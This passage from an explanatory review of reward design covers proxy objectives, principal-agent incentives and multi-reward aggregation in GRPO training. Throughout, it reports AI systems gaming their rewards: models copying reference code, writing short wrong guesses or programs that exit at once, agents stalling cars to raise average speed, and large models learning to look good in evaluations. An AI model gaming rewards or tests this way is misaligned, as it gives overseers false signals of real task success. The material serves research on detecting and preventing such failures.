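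Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, which real-world standards don't fit, and none of these papers shows that a company used such a reward in a car on public roads. The designers probably didn't intend to accept these crash rates. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted weights or terms until the car drove satisfactorily, which doesn't require calculating the crash rates that the final weights allow.

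One practical argument for small crash penalties is that a car still learning to drive crashes often, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or begin training with a car that already drives fairly well. Either way, designers should record the true value separately from the temporary one.

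### Who should set the weights?

Companies currently choose almost all of the weights because they have the data, can run the tests, and are responsible for the product. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes two possible roles for the designer. One is to pass on how a task is done, like a teacher, and the other is to reorganise how information flows through an activity. The designer of a feed has the second role, because publishers change what they make when the weights change. A company's interest in growth gives it no special authority over those changes.

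Users have the best claim to choose weights that affect only themselves, such as the balance between familiar and new music, but their wishes are difficult to turn into numbers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's stated preferences, and warns that it can mislead designers if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Users are also not neutral when their interests conflict with producers' interests. In the example of clicks and recommendations, users would choose the weights that require almost ten times as much effort from producers.

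Other decisions affect people who never use the system. Knox and colleagues say that pedestrians, cyclists and local residents have an interest in a self-driving car's reward, as do passengers, manufacturers and regulators. A passenger may reasonably choose between speed and comfort, but should not decide how much risk a pedestrian bears. Society already sets rough limits on that risk by letting 16-year-olds drive and banning drunk driving. A regulator could apply the same principle to software by setting a maximum rate of harm and letting the company choose weights that stay within it.

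Regulators then have to choose their own proxies. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel between disengagements, which happen when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Since safety drivers often take over to prevent a crash, a company could improve this figure by telling them to intervene less, and its cars might then crash more often. California also requires a report of every collision, which makes that trade-off easier to detect. But neither figure reflects how difficult the roads were, so a company could improve both by testing on easier roads.

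## Why do incomplete goals fail under strong optimisation?

Weights cannot protect a goal that the reward formula leaves out. Designers omit goals because they forget them, cannot measure them or think them minor, and the omission may do no visible harm for a while. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to work out when such an omission must eventually cause harm.

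### A feed with four goals

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a lowest possible level. The person can act only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it changes the world in small steps until the proxy can go no higher.

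Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The feed's true value is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so the attributes must satisfy A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Because of the squares, each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the last. Since well-being is extremely hard to measure and revenue is easy, the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

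Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot increases the true value, because a small cut in C and D allows a rise in A and B seven times as large. Once all four attributes reach 5, the exchange is one for one, and after that each step loses more in C and D than it gains in A and B. As the proxy rises by its last 1%, the true value falls by 12%. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the proxy can't tell when the true value starts to fall.

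Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

The damage depends on how low that level is. In the example it is zero, which limits the loss. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose the true value is A + C, the proxy is A alone, and the limit on resources is eᴬ + eᶜ ≤ 2. A can never exceed 0.69, but lowering C always allows slightly more A. The true value ends at about −9.3 if C can fall to −10, and at about −99.3 if C can fall to −100.

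These results assume that the proxy never changes, that the robot optimises it completely, and that it can always lower one attribute to make room for another. The last assumption is doubtful for some real goals. If users stopped engaging with a feed that lacked variety, a proxy for engagement would also protect diversity. A system with unused resources can also improve its proxy for a long time without taking anything from other goals. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) calls the results interesting but records a concern about how well they apply to real settings. One reviewer summarised the theorem as roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad state exists. For a real system, then, much depends on how bad the worst reachable state is.

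### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute outside the proxy. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, because nothing else changes. In the feed example, however, this rule would prevent any improvement. The starting point already uses all the resources, so A and B cannot both rise unless C or D falls.

The rule also requires the system to recognise every attribute it must leave unchanged. If designers could list and measure all of these attributes, they could have included them in the proxy. Some researchers avoid the need for a list by penalising any change to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

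The other remedy is to update the proxy during optimisation. The designer checks the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This cannot work if the robot can waste resources, for example by destroying diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, because it could do the damage before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

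The designer should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value gained per unit of resources. In the feed, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x), so A and B start at 0.5 and C and D at about 0.07. A + B is therefore the right proxy from the start until all four attributes reach 5, when the designer should stop the robot. A designer who notices late, say when C and D have fallen to 3, can still recover by making C + D the proxy for a while.

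To update an incomplete proxy, the designer has to notice the current levels of diversity and well-being, how much each matters compared with revenue, and when the order of priorities changes. The robot must also act slowly enough for the designer's checks to catch problems, and must not interfere with those checks. Updating is still easier than writing a complete proxy, because people can notice that a community has become unpleasant without a formula for well-being. In live products, though, some harm appears only long after the change that caused it.

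In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The designer puts the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity in the proxy and freezes the others. Trading A against C while B and D stay fixed brings A and C to 5 and raises the true value from 16 to 18. Doing the same with B and D then raises it to 20, the maximum. But this requires the system to keep the right attributes fixed and the designer to know all the sensitivities.

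### Why weaker incentives can work better

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions limiting how strongly a system optimises as another option. It also compares reward design to the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions are only partly visible. Economists found decades ago that weak incentives can be best in that situation.

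*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. Factories that pay by the piece have a similar problem, because workers may produce more but let quality fall or take poor care of shared machines.

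Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits of one more unit of effort on each. If the teacher is indifferent to risk and does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = B₁ − k·B₂

where k is the amount of effort that each extra unit on the measured task draws away from the unmeasured one. With B₁ = 3 and k = 0.5, the best bonus is 2 if B₂ is 2, and zero if B₂ is 6. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking, k is negative and the best bonus is higher than B₁.

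Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those qualities. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care. For a fixed fee, the contractor will therefore divide the hours as the homeowner asks. With even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, and so puts all the effort into speed.

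Contracts in the fast-food industry fit this theory. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees also own the long-term value of their store, so they have a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large bonus might neglect it. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

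The comparison between teachers and AI systems is imperfect, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about pupils' curiosity, while a ranker without weights has no way to order posts. A language model is more like the teacher, since it can already give reasonable answers before reinforcement learning begins. Weak optimisation preserves more of that behaviour, which is one reason to penalise drift from the starting model.

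### Sudden drops in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens to faulty rewards as agents become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on a "true" reward they had also defined. They varied capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

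| Fault in the reward | Example from the traffic task | Cases in which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure of a goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Monitoring speed only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

In four of these five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for a high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the others slightly, but larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Stopping a car can raise the average speed even though the people in it never arrive. If 20 cars drive at 27 metres per second, their average speed is 27, but if 19 drive at 30 and one stands still, the average is 28.5.

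Pan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on extrapolating from smaller models, because a larger one may adopt an entirely different strategy. They tried to detect such changes by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. All three detectors they report in detail worked well on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one, compared with 50% for guessing.

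The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred. A designer who checked the correlation before training could therefore have approved a faulty proxy.

The four-goal feed helps explain why wrong weights did less damage than wrong measures. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives A and B twice the weight of C and D, full optimisation ends at a true value of 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. Goals with low weights still receive some resources, unlike omitted goals. If A and B get ten times the weight, however, the true value ends at 15.5, below its starting point. Four cases are also too few to establish a general rule. One Atari proxy with a wrong weight did not lower the true reward as networks grew, but it did when agents trained for longer.

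Some of the results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. They counted this as a failure because their true reward was based on the cost of treatment, as it might be for a poor patient. In another version of the Atari game, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

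More capable models can find more loopholes, but a weak model may also learn to exploit the reward because it never succeeds honestly. In *Kevin* (2025), a project to train language models to write code for graphics chips, a small model often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own. The hacked answers were probably the only ones that earned any reward, so training reinforced them. The team switched to a more capable model to prevent this, but the new model still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the ones worth optimising unchanged.

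According to Wang and colleagues, when today's large models hack their rewards, they learn to look good in evaluations and rarely appear to fail the task completely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model can match existing human labels accurately and still be unreliable under optimisation. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, cite evidence that combining several reward models reduces hacking without eliminating it, because the models share systematic errors. They also cite a finding that penalising drift from the starting model is not enough when the proxy occasionally makes extreme errors.

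### Does adding objectives help?

Adding objectives to the proxy helps in the four-goal feed. A proxy that covers one attribute ends at a true value of 10, two at 14.1, three at 17.3 and all four at 20. Covering three is enough to finish above the starting value of 16. But this holds only because the omitted attribute cannot fall below zero. If the community's well-being could fall far enough, optimising a proxy for the other three goals could still be catastrophic.

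In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used rewards to train diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. When the only reward was GenEval, which checks whether a picture matches the objects and arrangement in the prompt, the model often drew the right objects but left out or simplified the background. Adding HPS, a score that predicts which images people prefer, led to richer scenes and more natural compositions.

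The second reward delayed hacking and made it less severe, but the shortcuts could still dominate after enough training. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. A penalty for drifting from the original model also slowed hacking, but runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar faults when they reached similar rewards. This evidence comes mainly from looking at images, and Liang and colleagues do not report how often hacking occurred or by how many training steps the second reward delayed it.

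Training jointly on GenEval, HPS and a third reward for matching the prompt, with equal weights, produced lower GenEval scores than training on GenEval alone. The newer of the two models scored 0.976 after training on GenEval alone and 0.924 after joint training. The older model scored 0.639 and 0.499, respectively. Part of the difference may be because the joint runs included fewer GenEval prompts. The lower scores do not necessarily mean lower quality, since the higher scores may partly reflect reward hacking.

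Changing what a platform shows can also improve an outcome that the platform does not measure. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items on each visit. Popular items have an average utility of 1 for everyone. Niche items have an average utility of −1 for most people, but for a small fraction p the average is (1 − p)/p, or 19 if p is 5%. Users choose one of the items or neither, with some random variation, and the platform counts choosing either item as engagement.

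When a platform shows two popular items, users choose something on 84.5% of visits. If a niche item replaces one of them, this engagement rate falls to 75.5% for most people and rises to nearly 100% for niche fans. A fan's utility rises from about 1.9 to 19, but their engagement can rise by only 15.5 percentage points because a choice counts the same whether the user is delighted or mildly interested. When fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, so it never learns who the fans are.

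Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each type and learning from what the user chooses. If the choices suggest that the user is not a fan, the platform switches to two popular items. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, in the limit where fans are very rare.

| Value of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
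|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that values future visits highly can therefore make users much better off on average with almost no loss of engagement. It needs to know that some users may get far more from niche items than their clicks reveal, but it does not need to measure utility. Besbes and colleagues found similar results in simulations where the platform did not know how much users valued each type. The study did not involve a real platform, and the benefits were uneven. While the platform is showing both types, all of the gain goes to the few fans, and the expected utility of ordinary users falls from 1.86 to 1.41 per visit.

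### When is another proxy worth adding?

Including many goals in a proxy is attractive because optimisation does not protect the goals that the proxy omits. Extra signals can also help a platform estimate a goal it cannot observe directly. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat the value of a post to the user as a hidden quantity and estimate it from observable signals. They applied the method to millions of Twitter users, but evaluated how well it captured value only qualitatively.

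The objection to adding proxies is that each one brings errors the system can exploit. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) suggests that reward models that predict human preferences poorly are the easiest to hack. If this hypothesis is right, adding a weak reward model may make training less reliable. According to Li and colleagues, even sound rewards can lead to failure if the rule for combining them is wrong.

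*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another risk, that of rewarding something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is possible only once every 1,000 steps, while staying at an intermediate stage earns 1 point per step. The goal is worth an average of 0.1 points per step, so the agent earns more by staying at the intermediate stage and never reaching the goal.

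The feed example can show when a flawed proxy is still worth having. Suppose the proxy already covers A, B and C, and the designers add a well-being classifier that scores D + 2G, where G stands for tricks that look like well-being but have no value. These tricks also use resources, so G² counts towards the limit of 100.

| Weight on the classifier | Well-being (D) | Tricks (G) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
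| 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

At full weight, well-being rises, but the tricks take so many resources from the other goals that the feed is worse than without the classifier. The best weight is 0.2. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point about workers who can manipulate a performance measure: the employer should balance the real work that an incentive encourages against the waste. If tricks raised the score only as much as real well-being did, even full weight would give 17.9, which is better than no classifier. The designers therefore need to know how easy the classifier is to fool, and to keep checking, because producers and models can learn new tricks.

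## How can combined rewards defeat the main goal in language-model training?

An extra reward can do harm even when it measures exactly what the designer wants. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on maths problems, giving it one point for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). When they asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the model wrote little more than the wrong answer, 1. A copy trained for correctness alone used 205 tokens to work out the right answer, 4.

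Correctness is the *primary reward* here because it covers the main task, and brevity is an *auxiliary reward* because it covers a desirable extra. Li and colleagues included correctness in the reward, unlike the feed designers, who left well-being out of their proxy. The model still failed at correctness because of how they combined the two rewards. They chose that combination deliberately to study the failure.

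### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of the research on this failure uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method scores each answer against the others:

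Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Aᵢ is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

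Developers with several rewards usually add them up and put the total into this formula. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, among the systems that use a weighted sum. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the model's rule-based training as a combination of rewards for accuracy and format. They use the same two rewards in their own maths experiments.

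### What the total hides

Adding the rewards first discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, shows this with a small example. Each prompt has two answers, and each answer is scored on two yes/no rewards, so its total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages when the rewards are added first | Advantages when each reward is normalised separately |
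|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

In the second row, one answer meets both goals and the other meets neither, yet GRPO gives the same training signal as when the answers differ on only one goal. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total rewards, which removes the difference between a reward gap of 1 and a gap of 2.

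Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the advantages. In the second row, the better answer gets 0.71 for each goal, or 1.41 in total. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as designers add rewards. Without this rescaling, training occasionally failed.

Separate normalisation does not always restore the lost information. In another of the paper's examples, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, although Liu and colleagues say its advantages would be non-zero. The first reward gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second gives exactly the opposite, so they cancel. If the first reward is for correctness and the second for brevity,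 neither method trains the model to prefer the correct answers in this group.

### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must request the right function from outside software in the right format. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. With GRPO, average accuracy was 30.2% and 76.3% of answers were correctly formatted. With GDPO, those figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model.

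They also tested a simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a variant of this fix, according to Liu and colleagues. In the tool-calling test, training with the simpler fix gave 29.3% accuracy, but none of the answers had the correct format.

In the maths tests, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

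| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO | Answers over the limit before training | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals with all three models, but every trained model was less accurate on AIME than before training. A designer who needs short answers might accept that loss. On four easier sets of problems, GDPO mostly matched or exceeded the original accuracy, and its lead over GRPO was less consistent for the two larger models.

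With both GDPO and GRPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. The model trained with GDPO then recovered the lost correctness and kept improving. The one trained with GRPO recovered less, and its correctness declined again after about 400 steps.

### When lower weights don't set priorities

Moderate cuts to the weight on length, meant to put correctness first, had little effect because the length reward was so much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and lowered the weight on length in steps. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25.

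Gating the length reward, so that only correct answers earned credit for brevity, worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's original 55.4%. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO with the same gated reward reached only 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of its answers over the limit. Once gating was in place, lowering the weight on length steadily produced longer answers, as a designer would expect.

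### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Yuan and colleagues found that a model's total reward could rise while it got worse at its main task. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, close to their maximum of 2.

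With these weights, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns two points, while a correct answer that is long and badly formatted earns one. The first kind is also much easier to produce. As the model produces more of these wrong answers, more groups contain no correct answer. Every answer in those groups gets the same accuracy reward, so accuracy has no effect on the advantages and the groups don't train the model to solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*, because it can happen even when every reward is meaningful.

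One remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It raises the weight of a reward that is lower than the others, varies a lot between answers, or has stopped improving. It computes one factor for each of these conditions, multiplies the three factors, and rescales the weights so that they average 1.

Suppose a model is trained on three yes/no rewards, none of which has changed recently. Accuracy averages 0.10, and format and length average 0.95 each. The method's default settings give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. With these weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.13 points, and a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.87.

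The table shows averages over three sets of maths problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. The accuracy-heavy weights were in the ratio 2:1:1.

| Training of Qwen3-4B with GRPO | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Accuracy-heavy fixed weights | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
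| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Equal weights beat AMRP on the average of the three criteria, but that average also weights the criteria equally, so it favours a model trained that way. Someone who wants correct answers would choose AMRP, but someone whose software rejects badly formatted answers might not, since about 30% of AMRP's answers break the format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, and the model often reaches its 3,000-token limit before writing the closing tags the format requires.

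The accuracy-heavy weights did better than equal weights on all three measures, but they still left the model less accurate than before training. AMRP did much better, scoring 57.39 when it only started from the accuracy-heavy weights and 60.19 when they kept influencing its adjustments throughout training. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting the weights during training.

Two further experiments suggest that adaptive weights matter more when improving one reward can hurt another. In the first, models answered questions from supplied passages and earned rewards for correctness and proper citation. On questions that call for long explanations, equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. AMRP raised citation to 77.0 and correctness to 65.3. In the second, the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and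 coherence, which mostly improved together, and AMRP beat equal weights by only about half a point out of 100. That experiment used the same reward model for training and grading, so people might not notice even this gain.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simple mathematical model. For a given prompt, a language model can behave in one of three ways. It can reason carefully, make a quick guess, or do something that earns nothing. A quick guess is always short and occasionally correct. Careful reasoning is usually correct and occasionally short as well. With one of the paper's settings, the chances are these:

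| Behaviour | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |
| Quick guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |

The quick guess has the higher total because it always earns its reward, even though most people would choose careful reasoning. The gap between the totals is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), where η is the chance of earning both rewards at once, which is the same for both behaviours, and ρ is the chance that careful reasoning is correct when it doesn't earn both. In the example, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

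Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up with the quick guess from any starting point, as long as η and ρ are both below 1. The theorem covers every rule that gives the same result when the two rewards are swapped, gives more for one success than for none, and gives no less for two than for one. In a calculation that started with 45% careful reasoning, 5% guessing and 50% behaviour that earns nothing, careful reasoning increased at first, but guessing then overtook it and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates. The theorem describes average updates over unlimited time, and a real training run may stop long before the change is complete.

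With equal weights, the problem is largely the reward rather than GRPO, because the designer asked for the highest total and got it. A designer who values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 would rate careful reasoning at 0.83 and guessing at 0.19, so the equally weighted reward poorly represented what that designer wanted. The natural correction is to use 0.9 and 0.1 as the reward weights, but even that may fail with GRPO.

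### Why a small weight can have a large effect

If a model writes four wrong answers to a hard prompt and only one is short, a weight of 0.1 on brevity gives rewards of (0.1, 0, 0, 0). The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the short answer has an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.05 = 1.5, and each of the others has −0.5. Rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), for one correct answer and three wrong ones, would give the same advantages.

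Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight whenever a group contains only two levels of reward, so a weight of 0.001 would give the same result. The weight still matters in groups that contain a correct answer, but on prompts that the model can rarely solve, most groups contain none.

Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe when no answer can earn both rewards. If careful reasoning succeeds half the time, the auxiliary weight has to stay below 52% of the primary weight when training starts mostly with careful reasoning, and below 29% when it starts mostly with guessing. If careful reasoning succeeds only 30% of the time, the 52% limit falls to 21%, and training that starts mostly with guessing leads to guessing at every ratio they tried, down to one thousandth. Training sets contain prompts of varying difficulty, so a weight that is safe for most prompts may still lead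 the model to guess on the hardest ones.

In the same simplified setting, leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserves the weights. Careful reasoning is then favoured whenever the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below the success rate of careful reasoning. But Li and colleagues tested this variant on language models only with equal weights, and accuracy collapsed in most of those tests. GDPO also keeps more of a weight's effect, because it applies the weight after normalising within the group. In the example, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the short answer's advantage to 0.15 before the batch-wide rescaling. But Liu and colleagues' experiment with the length reward shows that a weight can keep its arithmetic effect and still change behaviour very little.

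### How gating performed in tests

Li and colleagues call their remedy Trust-Anchored Gating. For one primary reward R_P and one auxiliary reward R_A, both yes/no, it computes

R = R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward counts. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long answer 0.5, and a correct and short answer 1. A short wrong answer can never have a positive advantage, because no answer in the group can score lower. In the same mathematical model, gating always leads to careful reasoning, provided that it sometimes succeeds.

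The maths experiments used problems from a difficult dataset and allowed at most 512 tokens per answer. The table gives pass@4 (the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts is correct) and the average answer length. The "minimum" rule gives credit only for answers that earn both rewards.

| Training with a brevity reward | Pass@4, Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens | Pass@4, Qwen3-4B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
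| None | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, gating the rewards lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points and made answers 44% shorter, compared with training for correctness alone. Summing the rewards produced nine-token guesses. Comparison with the untrained model's score of 0.076 makes summing look better than it was, because the untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens and many probably hit the limit before reaching a result.

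The minimum rule failed even though it gives no credit to a short wrong answer. It also gives no credit to a long correct one, so the easiest way to get any reward is a short guess that happens to be right. The minimum and the product are the same for yes/no rewards, so multiplying the two scores would not have helped. Gating avoids the problem because it still gives half a point for a long correct answer.

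A constraint requiring at least half of all answers to be short also failed. It used a self-adjusting weight like the one in Safe RLHF. Once the model met the requirement, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 updates, leaving correctness as the only reward. By then the model was guessing so consistently that rewarding correctness could not get it to reason again, and pass@4 on the 4-billion-parameter model still ended at 0.222. This supports Yuan and colleagues' account of why such a model gets stuck.

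In a second test, the auxiliary reward went to any answer with a negative final number, although only about 5% of correct answers are negative. The 0.9 and 0.1 weighting worked well on the 4-billion-parameter model, with a pass@4 of 0.616. With the same weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time, and its pass@4 was 0.040. Li and colleagues tried several auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, but lowering the weight only delayed the collapse. With gating, pass@4 was 0.632 on the larger model and 0.494 on the smaller one, about the same as with training for correctness alone.

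The results were similar for programming tasks with an auxiliary reward for speed. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.593 with the correctness reward alone, 0.350 with the sum of the two rewards and 0.595 with gating. When the speed reward required programs to finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the model trained on the sum mostly wrote programs that exited immediately.

In the negative-answer test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the summed reward seemed harmless for most of the run, with accuracy within about 2% of the model trained for correctness alone. Accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.711 with gating. A team that stopped the run early would have had no reason to reject the summed reward.

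Gating worked less well when Llama models had to be brief. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.766 on both the 3-billion and the 8-billion-parameter model, while gating gave 0.657 and 0.627. The constraint also kept accuracy above 0.6 on both models, so gating had little advantage over it.

### Where separate normalisation helps

Separate normalisation is most useful when rewards have very different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without correct answers to check against. One reward was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with each other, between 0 and 1. The other measured how confident the model was in each token, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When the team added the two rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on training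 as the agreement reward, a difference the stated weights did not show. Normalising each reward separately gave better results.

Training was still unstable, however, and the model's answers degenerated around step 240. When the team added a penalty on the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the model's growing certainty, training stayed stable for all 340 steps.

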